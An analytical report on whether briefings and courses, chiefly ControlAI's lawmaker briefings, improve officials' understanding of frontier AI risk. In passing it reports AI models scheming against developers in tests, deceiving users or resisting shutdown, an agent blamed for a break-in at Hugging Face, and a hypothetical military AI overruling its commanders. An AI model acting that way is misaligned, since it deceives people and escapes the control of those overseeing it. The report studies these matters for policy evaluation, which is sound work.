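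One solution is to teach officials how to weigh evidence and leave the conclusions to them. The Pakistani trial is encouraging because officials who took its econometrics course made better use of a deworming study. The course would need changing for AI, though, because it also made officials keener on randomized trials and less willing to pay for weaker evidence. That suits a choice between two school programs, but nobody can run a randomized trial of whether humans will lose control of AI. The evidence on that question consists of tests on current models, incidents and arguments about how future systems will behave. An official who had learned to trust only trials might dismiss all of it. A course on frontier AI risk should therefore teach what a safety test can and cannot rule out, and how to act when better proof may come too late.

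Party politics will also limit what briefings can do. Veterans bills had support from both parties, and only one of the 16 got any "no" votes on the House floor. AI policy in the American states once looked bipartisan too, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) traces how it began to divide the parties. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, an interview with two researchers, describes party alignments as one influence on whether a state's AI laws aim to protect consumers or promote economic growth. If briefings mostly move people who already lean toward supporting an AI bill, they could add active supporters but win over few opponents. Cue-taking would not help much, because members of different parties seldom share offices.

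Training may work better in groups that include both parties. In another of Zelizer's experiments, first-term members from both parties met to discuss bills chosen by lottery. Discussing a bill made members more likely to cosponsor it, especially when the sponsor was from the other party. Zelizer's explanation is that legislators know least about the other party's proposals, so they learn the most from discussing them. The group discussed only nine bills, on subjects such as child safety seats and letting buses use the highway shoulder, and AI is already more divisive than either. Still, the finding favors courses that teach Republicans and Democrats together, as Stanford tries to do, over briefings for one office at a time.

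AI lessons also go out of date faster than lessons in economics or statistics. The Pakistani officials could still use in May what they had read in November because regression methods had not changed. A staffer who learns in the spring that no model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack may falsely reassure a member in the fall. The flawed veterans bill shows the opposite danger, that people can keep repeating a warning after the problem is gone. AI bills change as senators negotiate, so a briefer who criticizes a clause has to come back once the sponsor has rewritten it.

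Timing also matters because policymakers often have only weeks or months to act on an issue, according to *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, while academic research takes years. In Zelizer's experiments, members took cues from their officemates only on bills that came to a vote. A sensible program would use a course to teach material that changes slowly, such as how developers test models, and keep experts on call for the week when a committee amends the bill. The congressional trial with child-policy researchers suggests that offices will use such a service if someone else organizes it.

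The students also differ. All 76 legislators whom Zelizer approached agreed to meet, and the Pakistani workshop was compulsory. The curious aides who sign up for voluntary AI courses may learn more than a random group would, or less if they already know the basics. In either case, their results would be weak evidence of what a course could do for the rest of Congress.

In Congress, it is also usually an aide who takes the course, while the member votes. None of these experiments tested whether what an aide learns reaches the member. Zelizer thought that legislators with larger staffs might share less with one another because they leave the research to aides, or more if the aides work together across offices. An aide who condenses a three-day course into a two-minute summary on the way to the floor could leave out much of it. Members in Zelizer's experiments responded most strongly when they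 and an officemate had both heard about a bill, so it would be worth briefing the member as well as the aide, ideally just before the vote.

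## What have briefings on frontier AI risk achieved?

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. It briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany between November 2024 and August 2026, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. The group publishes counts of its meetings and its public supporters, so readers can estimate how often a meeting leads to public support.

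### What happens in a meeting

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so she first looked for members who had shown an interest in AI, which was slow. Emailing members without an introduction worked better than she expected, though some replied only after repeated reminders. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

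Two people from ControlAI usually give the briefing, which lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she begins with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the largest AI companies. She starts with the statement because a policy adviser has little authority to make such a claim alone. Some lawmakers object that chief executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. She answers that independent scientists signed too, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions to speak freely.

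The group then explains how developers make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from data, and its developers can't read its workings the way they can read code. The group's slogan for this is "AI is grown, not built." To illustrate loss of control, García Martínez recommends a study by Apollo Research, a safety lab, which found that models could scheme against their developers in tests. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which their makers have to show are safe before they go into use. She brings newspaper articles, and lawmakers often ask to keep them.

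ControlAI then asks the lawmaker to sign a public statement. It learned to mention practical steps like this early. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

### What lawmakers knew beforehand

García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the first 70 or so parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Gabriel Alfour, who helped found ControlAI, writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most of the lawmakers the group meets have not heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk from it.

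These are the briefers' impressions, and campaigners have a reason to think their audience needs them. The specific mistakes they report are more informative than the percentages. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop an AI project if it posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez also found that lawmakers were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. ControlAI could measure how much a briefing teaches by giving a short quiz that includes both points before and after the meeting.

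### The counts, country by country

| Where | When | Briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | May 2025 | 70+ lawmakers | About 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| All countries | January 2026 | 200+ lawmakers | 110+, all in the UK |
| UK | February 2026 | 150+ lawmakers | 112 |
| UK | May 2026 | 160+ meetings | 125 |
| US | May 2026 | 18 members, and staff in 90+ offices | No count |
| Canada | November 2026 | 135+ lawmakers, all by one person | 40+ |

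Dividing the last column by the one before it doesn't give a reliable success rate, because most of the pairs count different groups of lawmakers. The January figures, from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, would give 55 percent, but the 110 supporters are all British, while the 200 lawmakers briefed include roughly 50 in Canada and Germany, according to a later summary by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). The February figures, from Alfour, cover only the UK and give 75 percent. That is too high, because some supporters signed without ever having a briefing.

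The best figure comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which reports that about 48.5 percent of UK politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, so the numerator and denominator cover the same group. It still needs some caution because ControlAI supplied the data. Lgonza and a co-author also disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff.

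If the 160 meetings were with 160 different politicians, a rate of 48.5 percent would mean that meetings led to about 78 signatures. The other 47 of the 125 supporters, more than a third, would then have joined in other ways. Some signed by email, and others supported the campaign before their meeting.

The rate also seems to have risen. If one in three of the first 70 lawmakers signed, or about 23, then roughly 55 of the next 90 must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5 percent. That would be about 60 percent of the later group, unless some of the first 70 changed their minds afterward. The briefers may have improved with practice. García Martínez also says lawmakers found it easier to join once they saw trusted colleagues on the list. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing the group to others.

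In Canada, Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who writes as Ishual, has given nearly all the briefings. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that he has briefed more than 100 MPs and 20 senators since July 2025. That is nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament. Dividing 40 supporters by 135 briefings gives 30 percent, but some supporters may never have met Buteau. One MP also signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, according to the AI Governance Tracker, so part of the support may reflect a party's decision rather than each member's response to a briefing.

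ControlAI's account of its American work doesn't say how many lawmakers became supporters, so a US rate of support can't be calculated. By May 2026 it had met 18 members, about 3 percent of Congress. Most of its American meetings have been with aides, who can't commit their member to anything.

These rates would not hold for lawmakers in general because the people who accept a meeting, like those who take voluntary courses, are probably already curious or worried about AI. Some supporters knew about AI beforehand, such as Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who appears in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. By May 2026 ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

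ControlAI could cheaply test whether its briefings change what lawmakers say in Parliament. It emails lawmakers it doesn't know, so it could draw lots to decide whom to invite first, much as Zelizer did with veterans' bills, and compare what the two groups say six months later. The comparison should include everyone invited, even those who never replied.

### What does a signature show?

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. Signing the statement requires less than that. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever the signatory believes. The second paragraph praises specialized AI for science and medicine, then warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".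 The last sentence calls on the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

A Labour MP could sign this to support a promise their own party made, and a Conservative could sign it to embarrass the government for breaking one. Either could agree with all of it without being able to explain how an AI system might escape human control.

Still, most signatures probably reflect some real agreement. When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The first supporters risked looking foolish, but that risk shrank as the list grew, so early signatures are better evidence of conviction than later ones.

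García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so she looks at what they do afterward. About half of them decline to sign, which makes politeness a limited explanation for why the others do.

Political advantage is harder to rule out as a reason for signing. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 percent of British respondents supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. The briefers show lawmakers such polls. British subscribers to the group's mailing list have also sent more than 10,000 emails, which Lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures.

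Some people who worry about frontier AI risk think shallow support could do harm. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that governments may regulate AI for unrelated reasons, which could make it harder to pass rules against the worst dangers later. Governments that hear only that a technology is powerful may also race to build it. ControlAI's briefings explain the danger, which makes regulation for unrelated reasons less likely, but the number of signatures doesn't show how much of the explanation lawmakers remember.

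### From signatures to a bill

Actions that take time or carry political risk are better evidence than a signature. In December 2025, the MP who opened a debate on AI safety thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In January 2026, peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one specifically about an international moratorium.

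Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, went further in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), calling for the pursuit of superintelligence to be made illegal. In March 2026 he proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which was written with ControlAI's input. That summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the idea.

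On September 8, 2026, he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offenses punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and would restrict work that leads toward superintelligence. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, 2026). The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on November 13. Bills from individual MPs have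 little chance of passing without government support, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

The letter is stronger evidence of agreement than the original statement, because its signatories backed a particular bill and a complete ban. The Labour members among them were also pressing their own government to go further than it wanted. At least 20 or so of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters did not sign the letter. Some may have missed the email, but others probably want regulation without a ban.

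The briefings do not deserve all the credit for the letter. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic insiders had alarmed the US Congress that same week. Sobel's case for his bill also relied partly on the break-in at Hugging Face. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled a similar bill on September 23. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions support from AI company employees and describes the bill as unlikely to pass, but does not connect it to ControlAI's briefings.

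In Canada, the main result so far is a series of parliamentary hearings, which Miotti attributes to ControlAI's work. Alfour testified to the House of Commons ethics committee alongside Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, according to the House of Commons. Miotti appeared at a later session. Witnesses' recommendations included starting negotiations on an international ban, according to openparliament.ca. The hearings put the argument on the public record, where opponents can answer it, but with so many campaigners among the witnesses, they resembled a larger briefing. A committee report that accepted some recommendations and rejected others, with reasons, would show more about what members had understood.

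Lgonza compares ControlAI's UK campaign with eight others. ControlAI won its 125 supporters in 16 months with about three people briefing politicians. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took five and a half years to reach 246. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, collected 412 MPs' signatures and got a climate law in three and a half years, but it had well over 100 staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has recruited lawmakers quickly for its size, but the Big Ask suggests that changing the law takes a much larger public campaign.

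### Showing lawmakers what AI can do

Some organizers demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to lawmakers instead of describing them. In April 2026, a Homeland Security research center and a House committee held a closed-door session for House members. Researchers showed them frontier models without safety guardrails, and the models readily gave instructions for violent attacks and hacking, according to AESOP Academy (2026). The organizers do not appear to have measured what members learned or did afterward, so the session's results cannot be compared with ControlAI's counts.

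There are good reasons to expect a demonstration to work. Most lawmakers know AI as a tool for drafting speeches, and García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. A demonstration also relies less on authority than ControlAI's opening, which works because famous people signed a statement. A member who watches a model plan an attack has seen some of the evidence directly.

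The audience at a demonstration sees only the requests the presenter picks. If a model explains how to make a weapon, that doesn't show that a beginner could follow the instructions, and running it with the guardrails removed doesn't test how well they work in normal use. A fairer session would run each request with the guardrails on and off, and let members suggest some of the requests.

Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because superintelligence doesn't exist. The nearest substitutes are tests like Apollo Research's and real incidents like the one at Hugging Face. These show that current systems sometimes work around their operators, but a lawmaker still needs an argument connecting that behavior to a danger of extinction.

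### Education or lobbying?

ControlAI's briefings are lobbying, since they end with a request to sign something, and the group openly advocates a global ban. The objection is that a lawmaker who knows little about AI hears one side for 45 minutes and then commits to a public position. García Martínez prepares answers to common objections, but nothing in her account suggests that the briefers present the skeptics' strongest case. Omaar, by contrast, told senators in a statement to the Senate forum that experts disagreed.

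The problem has grown as ControlAI has asked for more. By February 2026 its conversations with lawmakers had moved on to a ban on superintelligence, on the grounds that it "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control, which is a fair description of current research. The claim that nobody ever could is a prediction, and experts disagree about it, so a good teacher would distinguish the two claims.

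Campaigners say that AI companies are already lobbying governments. In CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025), Miotti says that AI firms are pressing the British and American governments to stall. Lgonza counts 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that the industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

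This is a good defense of lobbying, but it doesn't make lobbying education. The companies' recorded meetings are with ministers, while ControlAI mainly sees backbenchers. A backbencher who hears only from ControlAI still gets an unbalanced picture, even if a minister has heard the opposite.

García Martínez also defends the quality of the briefings. She gives every party the same message and advises advocates to admit what they don't know and say how certain they are. Those are a teacher's habits, and the briefings teach some things that an informed skeptic would accept, such as how developers train a neural network. But *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends judging work on AI governance "by minds moved", whereas a teacher can succeed with a student who understands the argument and rejects it.

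ControlAI could narrow the gap by leaving lawmakers the statement and two pages by a skeptic of its choice, instead of asking them to sign on the spot. Fewer might sign, but those who did would be better able to defend their position when a minister or company lobbyist challenged it.

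## Do officials understand frontier AI risk better, and can the programs take credit?

More officials have heard of frontier AI risk than a few years ago, and more say publicly that it worries them. But nobody appears to have published a test of what legislators, their staff or regulators know about it, so it is unknown whether they understand it better.

Researchers would need separate questions to measure whether officials have heard of a risk, whether they worry about it, and whether they can judge a bill, since an official can do one without the next.

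| What the researcher wants to know | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Has the official heard of the risk? | How much have you heard about the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI? |
| Does it worry the official? | How likely is it that advanced AI will cause human extinction? |
| Does the official understand it well enough to judge a bill? | A bill requires AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful models. One company has already let the public download its model. Could it comply? |

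Only the question about the bill has a right answer. The company could switch off the copies on its own computers, but not those that other people have downloaded. Supporters and opponents of the bill should agree on that. The example resembles the AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. That bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

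Some members of Congress seem to be worried about AI, or at least to want to act on it, without having gotten much further. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI" and that the boss has given them no other direction.

### What the surveys asked

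| Who | When | Replies | Closest thing to a knowledge question |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislative offices | December 2021 to early 2022 | 129, about 2 percent of those invited | How much they had heard about AI |
| US local officials | 2022 and 2023 | 524, then 504 | Whether they felt "adequately informed" |
| British MPs | May 2023 | 108 of 650 | Whether they felt they understood AI's implications |
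| Congressional aides | Reported in February 2026 | Not published | None |

For the state survey, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators and heard back from offices in 44 states. They asked, "How much have you heard about artificial intelligence (AI) before today?" and offered four answers, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". Nearly all the other questions about AI were about opinions or past involvement. About 96 percent of respondents wanted AI to be carefully managed, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating right away than to wait.

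The survey barely covered frontier AI risk. It introduced AI with examples such as spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis and self-driving cars, and its closest question to large-scale danger was about autonomous weapons. Aides could answer for legislators. Respondents resembled state legislators overall, except that more were Republican (65 percent, compared with 54 percent), but only 2 percent of those emailed responded, and they were probably more interested in AI policy than their colleagues. The survey also closed before ChatGPT came out, so it is most useful as a baseline.

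Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US officials before and after ChatGPT's release (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two rounds. Different people answered each time, but with about 500 in each round, chance alone would very rarely produce an 18-point gap. ChatGPT's release is a far more likely cause of the increase than any education program. Just over half of the officials did not feel adequately informed about AI, but that doesn't show what they misunderstood.

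The British figures come from Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll for a network of people who work on AI policy. Only 23 percent of the MPs, or about 25 people, felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Just 6 percent thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

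A general election has since replaced about half of those MPs, and no newer poll of MPs about AI seems to exist. Savanta interviewed 100 MPs online in the autumn of 2025 for its *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), which covered a different subject. Adding five factual questions about AI to a similar poll would not be hard, and would give the first estimate of what MPs know, accurate to within about ten percentage points.

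There is apparently no poll of how well members of the European Parliament understand AI, but there are transcripts of their hearings. *Navigating the AI frontier* analyzes what members said in hearings of a special committee on AI before the AI Act, and concludes that their comprehension was limited. Some members considered AI sentient and able to regulate itself. The study was about bias and discrimination, and politicians speak loosely in hearings, so it can't show how many members held such beliefs, though a test easily could.

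HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57 percent of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules and 37 percent wanted federal rules only. An aide can have a firm view on whether states should regulate AI without knowing what a developer's safety test involves. The report gives no sample size or response rate, so its figure of 77 percent for Republican women could mean 10 people out of 13 or 100 out of 130. About 12,000 aides work on Capitol Hill, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

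None of these surveys measured knowledge, and asking people whether they feel informed is a poor substitute. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds that people's ratings of their own knowledge often have little or no relation to what they know. The pattern holds for AI too. The same paper presents a test with right and wrong answers, the AI Competency Objective Scale, which could serve as a model for testing officials, though they would need new questions about legislation and frontier models.

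### Worry can rise within an hour

A survey at a public talk shows how easily a researcher could mistake persuasion for learning. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

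*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61 percent of respondents did not change their answer.

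The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their answers the most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to prove anything.

There was no control group, but the two surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is an unlikely explanation for the change in answers. Social pressure is more likely, because people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously. Nobody tested whether the audience could explain an argument they had heard, or Kestin's best objection to it.

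The audience members were not officials, and 93 percent of them already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Still, ControlAI mostly briefs lawmakers who are new to the subject, and they would probably leave a 45-minute meeting more worried and more certain. That might happen whether or not they could answer the question about the downloaded model.

### What officials say in public

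Public statements show which members have heard of the danger, though they can't replace a test. *What Washington Says About AGI* reviewed the public statements of every member of Congress and found roughly 20, fewer than 4 percent, who took artificial general intelligence seriously. That count is rough because AI models found and scored the statements, and members may hold views they have never stated. Among the members who took the technology seriously, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Rep. Bill Foster were concerned about safety, while Reps. Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie spoke only about losing a race to China.

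At a June 2025 House hearing on why American AI must lead, members also raised concerns about losing control of AI. One member opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Rep. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that other nations would have to deal with. Rep. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Moran, who later cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, asked what surprises could follow if AI began to do AI research. His question is better evidence of understanding than the movie clip, because to ask it he had to see how one development might lead to another.

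The House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on April 16, 2026, covered a wider mix of topics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Rep. Dave Min posted on his website, describes members raising pornographic deepfakes, energy use, federal employees who give chatbots sensitive data, and how a district can attract AI companies. Rep. Eli Crane asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

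Crane had clearly heard of the risk and seemed worried. His question doesn't show how much he understood, but asking it was a sensible way to learn more. Rep. John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. That is a loss-of-control problem, since the system would be overruling the people in charge of it, although it is very different from the usual extinction scenario. A good teacher could have started from his example and asked how anyone would detect such a tendency before the military bought the system.

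A detailed bill takes more work than a question, but its sponsor may not be the person who understands the subject. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that month. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Somebody who worked on the draft knew a good deal about how developers manage risk, but the text doesn't show whether that was a member, an aide, a lawyer who drafts for Congress or an outside expert. Sobel's British bill is a clearer reason not to infer legislators' knowledge from their bills, because ControlAI drafted it.

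In the most prominent statement so far, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30, 2026 that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026). He called for an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

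Burnham's warning closely followed a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which he asked the institute to publish. Its leaders wrote that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". He kept some of that caution when he said AI "could" soon reach the point of improving itself, but less when he said the world was approaching a tipping point. He had clearly grasped the main argument, but his short statement to MPs gives little sign of whether he could judge the strength of the evidence for it.

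### Which came first?

A program can't have caused a statement or bill that came before it taught anyone, and neither can a news event that hadn't happened yet. The table lists the main statements and bills alongside the events that might have caused them.

| Date | Events | What officials said or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a statement on extinction risk | Lieu signs it too |
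| June 2025 | | House hearing on AI and China turns to loss of control |
| December 2025 | | ControlAI passes 100 supporters among UK lawmakers; MPs debate AI safety |
| March 2026 | | Sobel proposes emergency shutdown powers |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos Preview model | House roundtable |
| June 2026 | US government restricts two newer Anthropic models | Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft |
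| July 2026 | Hugging Face reports a break-in, and OpenAI admits its agent was responsible | Three frontier AI bills in Congress |
| September 2026 | AI company employees warn of extinction | Bills to ban superintelligence in the UK and US |
| November 2026 | Cyberattack on the UK's welfare department | Burnham's warning |

Mythos is the most popular explanation in Washington for officials' interest in frontier AI risk, but some of that interest came earlier. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits the news with waking "the sleeping giant that is Congress". Many members at the roundtable that month mentioned the model. The June 2025 hearing, however, took place about ten months earlier. In Britain, more than 100 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's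 statement by December 9, 2025 (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*), and MPs debated AI safety the next day. On March 5, 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer to Parliament that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously.

The break-in at Hugging Face became public on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI accepted responsibility and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill creating a framework for testing frontier models before release. Lieu and Moran introduced their own bill on July 23, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, on federal oversight of frontier AI, the same month. Some of this work was clearly under way before the break-in, even though the timing makes it look like the cause of all three bills. Obernolte and Trahan had published their long draft in June, and Warner's staff are unlikely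 to have written a whole testing bill in the five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The break-in may have helped the sponsors find allies and decide when to act, even if it didn't teach them about the risk.

Bernie Sanders's bill was more a response to the year's news. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he announced it on September 3, the day OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence. Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at AI companies. Sanders also cited public warnings from the companies' employees. LaCasse also links that autumn's wider burst of proposals in Congress to the cyber incidents.

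The effect of press coverage is harder to separate from that of the programs, because the press reports every event and the programs use its coverage too. García Martínez, for example, takes newspaper articles to her briefings. If a lawmaker signs after reading one, the reporter and the briefer could both reasonably claim some credit.

Voters also gave politicians a reason to act. In *New Polling*, a poll released by the AI Policy Institute, 81 percent of voters in closely contested House districts supported rules for AI and 8 percent wanted none. The institute advocates for such rules, so the poll's wording calls for caution, but a member in a tight race would notice a margin like that. In February 2025, when ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for only a few months, Perrigo (2025) reported in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* that British voters also wanted far stricter AI rules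 than their government did.

Lobbyists were pushing for different policies. In late July, Nvidia's chief executive met Warner and Ted Cruz to argue for AI models that anyone can download, and OpenAI's chief executive also met Cruz. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a petition asking the government to preserve the option of slowing AI development. Lau and colleagues list these efforts alongside the new bills. An aide who followed all this closely for a month would have learned something about frontier AI without attending a course.

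### How much credit can the programs claim?

ControlAI has the best claim to credit, especially for Britain before April 2026. Its campaign's supporters there signed before Mythos and before the break-in. lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had publicly signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began. ControlAI also helped write Sobel's amendment in March, so the connection there doesn't depend on timing alone. The briefings probably brought the danger to the attention of lawmakers who would otherwise have heard of it later, but this evidence doesn't show how well those lawmakers understood it.

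The case for crediting the campaign with Burnham's warning is weaker. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026, and Burnham now plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, as lawmakers asked in their September letter. But his four principles don't include the ban on superintelligence that they also wanted. Before speaking, he had received the institute's letter, met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and learned that the attack on the welfare department had probably involved AI. Any of these could have prompted his warning without the campaign.

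Lieu, the only legislator lgonza found, signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, about a year and a half before ControlAI's first briefings. Moran asked his question about automated research when ControlAI was barely active in Washington. ControlAI doesn't seem necessary to explain either man's interest.

Stanford's boot camp can't take credit for the FRONTIER Act through Obernolte's aide Will Burns, because Obernolte introduced the bill before the August 2026 course. Burns was already working on AI bills when he applied, which illustrates a general problem with crediting courses for laws their alumni worked on. Offices that plan to write an AI bill have good reason to send someone to an AI course, so a course could have a long list of graduates who worked on such bills even if it taught them nothing.

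### A test that could separate the causes

Assigning places by lottery would separate a course's effect from other influences, because the aides who missed out would still read the same news and hear from the same lobbyists. Stanford could run such a test with its own applicants.

Every suitable applicant would take a short test when applying, before knowing who had a place, so that disappointment could not affect how hard they tried. Stanford would then draw names at random, with separate draws for Democrats and Republicans to keep the class balanced. The draw should be by office, so that if two aides to the same member applied, both or neither would get places. Otherwise an aide who attended might explain the material to one who didn't, and the evaluation would understate how much the course taught. Zelizer found that state legislators who shared offices passed on what they learned.

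Both groups would take a second test soon after the course and a third about a year later. The third should come in late July, just before the next boot camp, so that no one in the untrained group has attended by then. Rejected applicants need a reason to keep taking tests. The university could not promise all of them a place the next August, but after the final test it could offer them recorded lectures and a class with the speakers in Washington.

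The questions should have answers that a campaigner and a skeptic both accept. They could cover what a safety test can rule out, who can change a model after its release, and what current law already requires of developers. Each round needs new questions of equal difficulty, because people remember old ones. The test should also include a short practice bill with two or three hidden flaws, such as a shutdown rule that doesn't cover downloaded models. Participants would write a one-page memo advising their member on the bill, and graders would score the memos without knowing who had taken the course.

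To make the results easier to interpret, half of the questions should be about frontier AI risk and half about subjects to which the boot camp gives more time, such as chips and healthcare. If scores rose only on chips and healthcare, the course would be teaching those subjects well but not improving officials' understanding of frontier AI risk. Researchers should also ask how worried people are, but report the answers separately and without a score, because an aide can learn more and become less worried.

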